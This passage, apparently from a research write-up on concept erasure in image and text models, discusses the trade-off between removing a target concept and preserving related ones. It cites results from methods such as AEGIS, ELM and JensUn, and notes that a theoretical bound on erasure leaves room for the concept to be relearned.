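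However, the listed neighbours of dogs include puppies and labradors, and those of horses include mares and foals. If dogs have been fully erased from a model, it shouldn't generate labradors, so part of this "damage" is successful erasure. Donkeys are a fairer test for horses because they aren't horses themselves. With five further targets, including snakes, trees and cars, the link between overlap and damage was much weaker. The share of neighbours kept, averaged over four methods, fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as the overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

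Current methods trade off erasing a concept against sparing its neighbours, but the size of this trade-off remains uncertain. *AEGIS*, by Li and colleagues, reports lower attack success with equal or better image quality. When the training update that protects other concepts works against the erasure, the method removes the conflicting part, and otherwise it leaves that update unchanged. But its quality scores measure pictures in general, so they could miss damage to close neighbours, as AdvUnlearn's near-perfect score on unrelated concepts shows.

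The inequality isn't specific to images, and some results for text fit it. ELM, for example, also suppressed much of the safe biology close to its target. Separate facts may overlap much less, since JensUn erased 100 of them while accuracy on related questions fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%. Wang and colleagues tested only objects in image models, so the overlap for a subject like virology is unknown. The smoothness assumption may also be weaker for text, where a small change in activations can switch the answer from one letter to another. That would make L large and the limit loose.

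The inequality also covers only a model's responses to prompts, so a model could satisfy it and still relearn the concept after a single training step.
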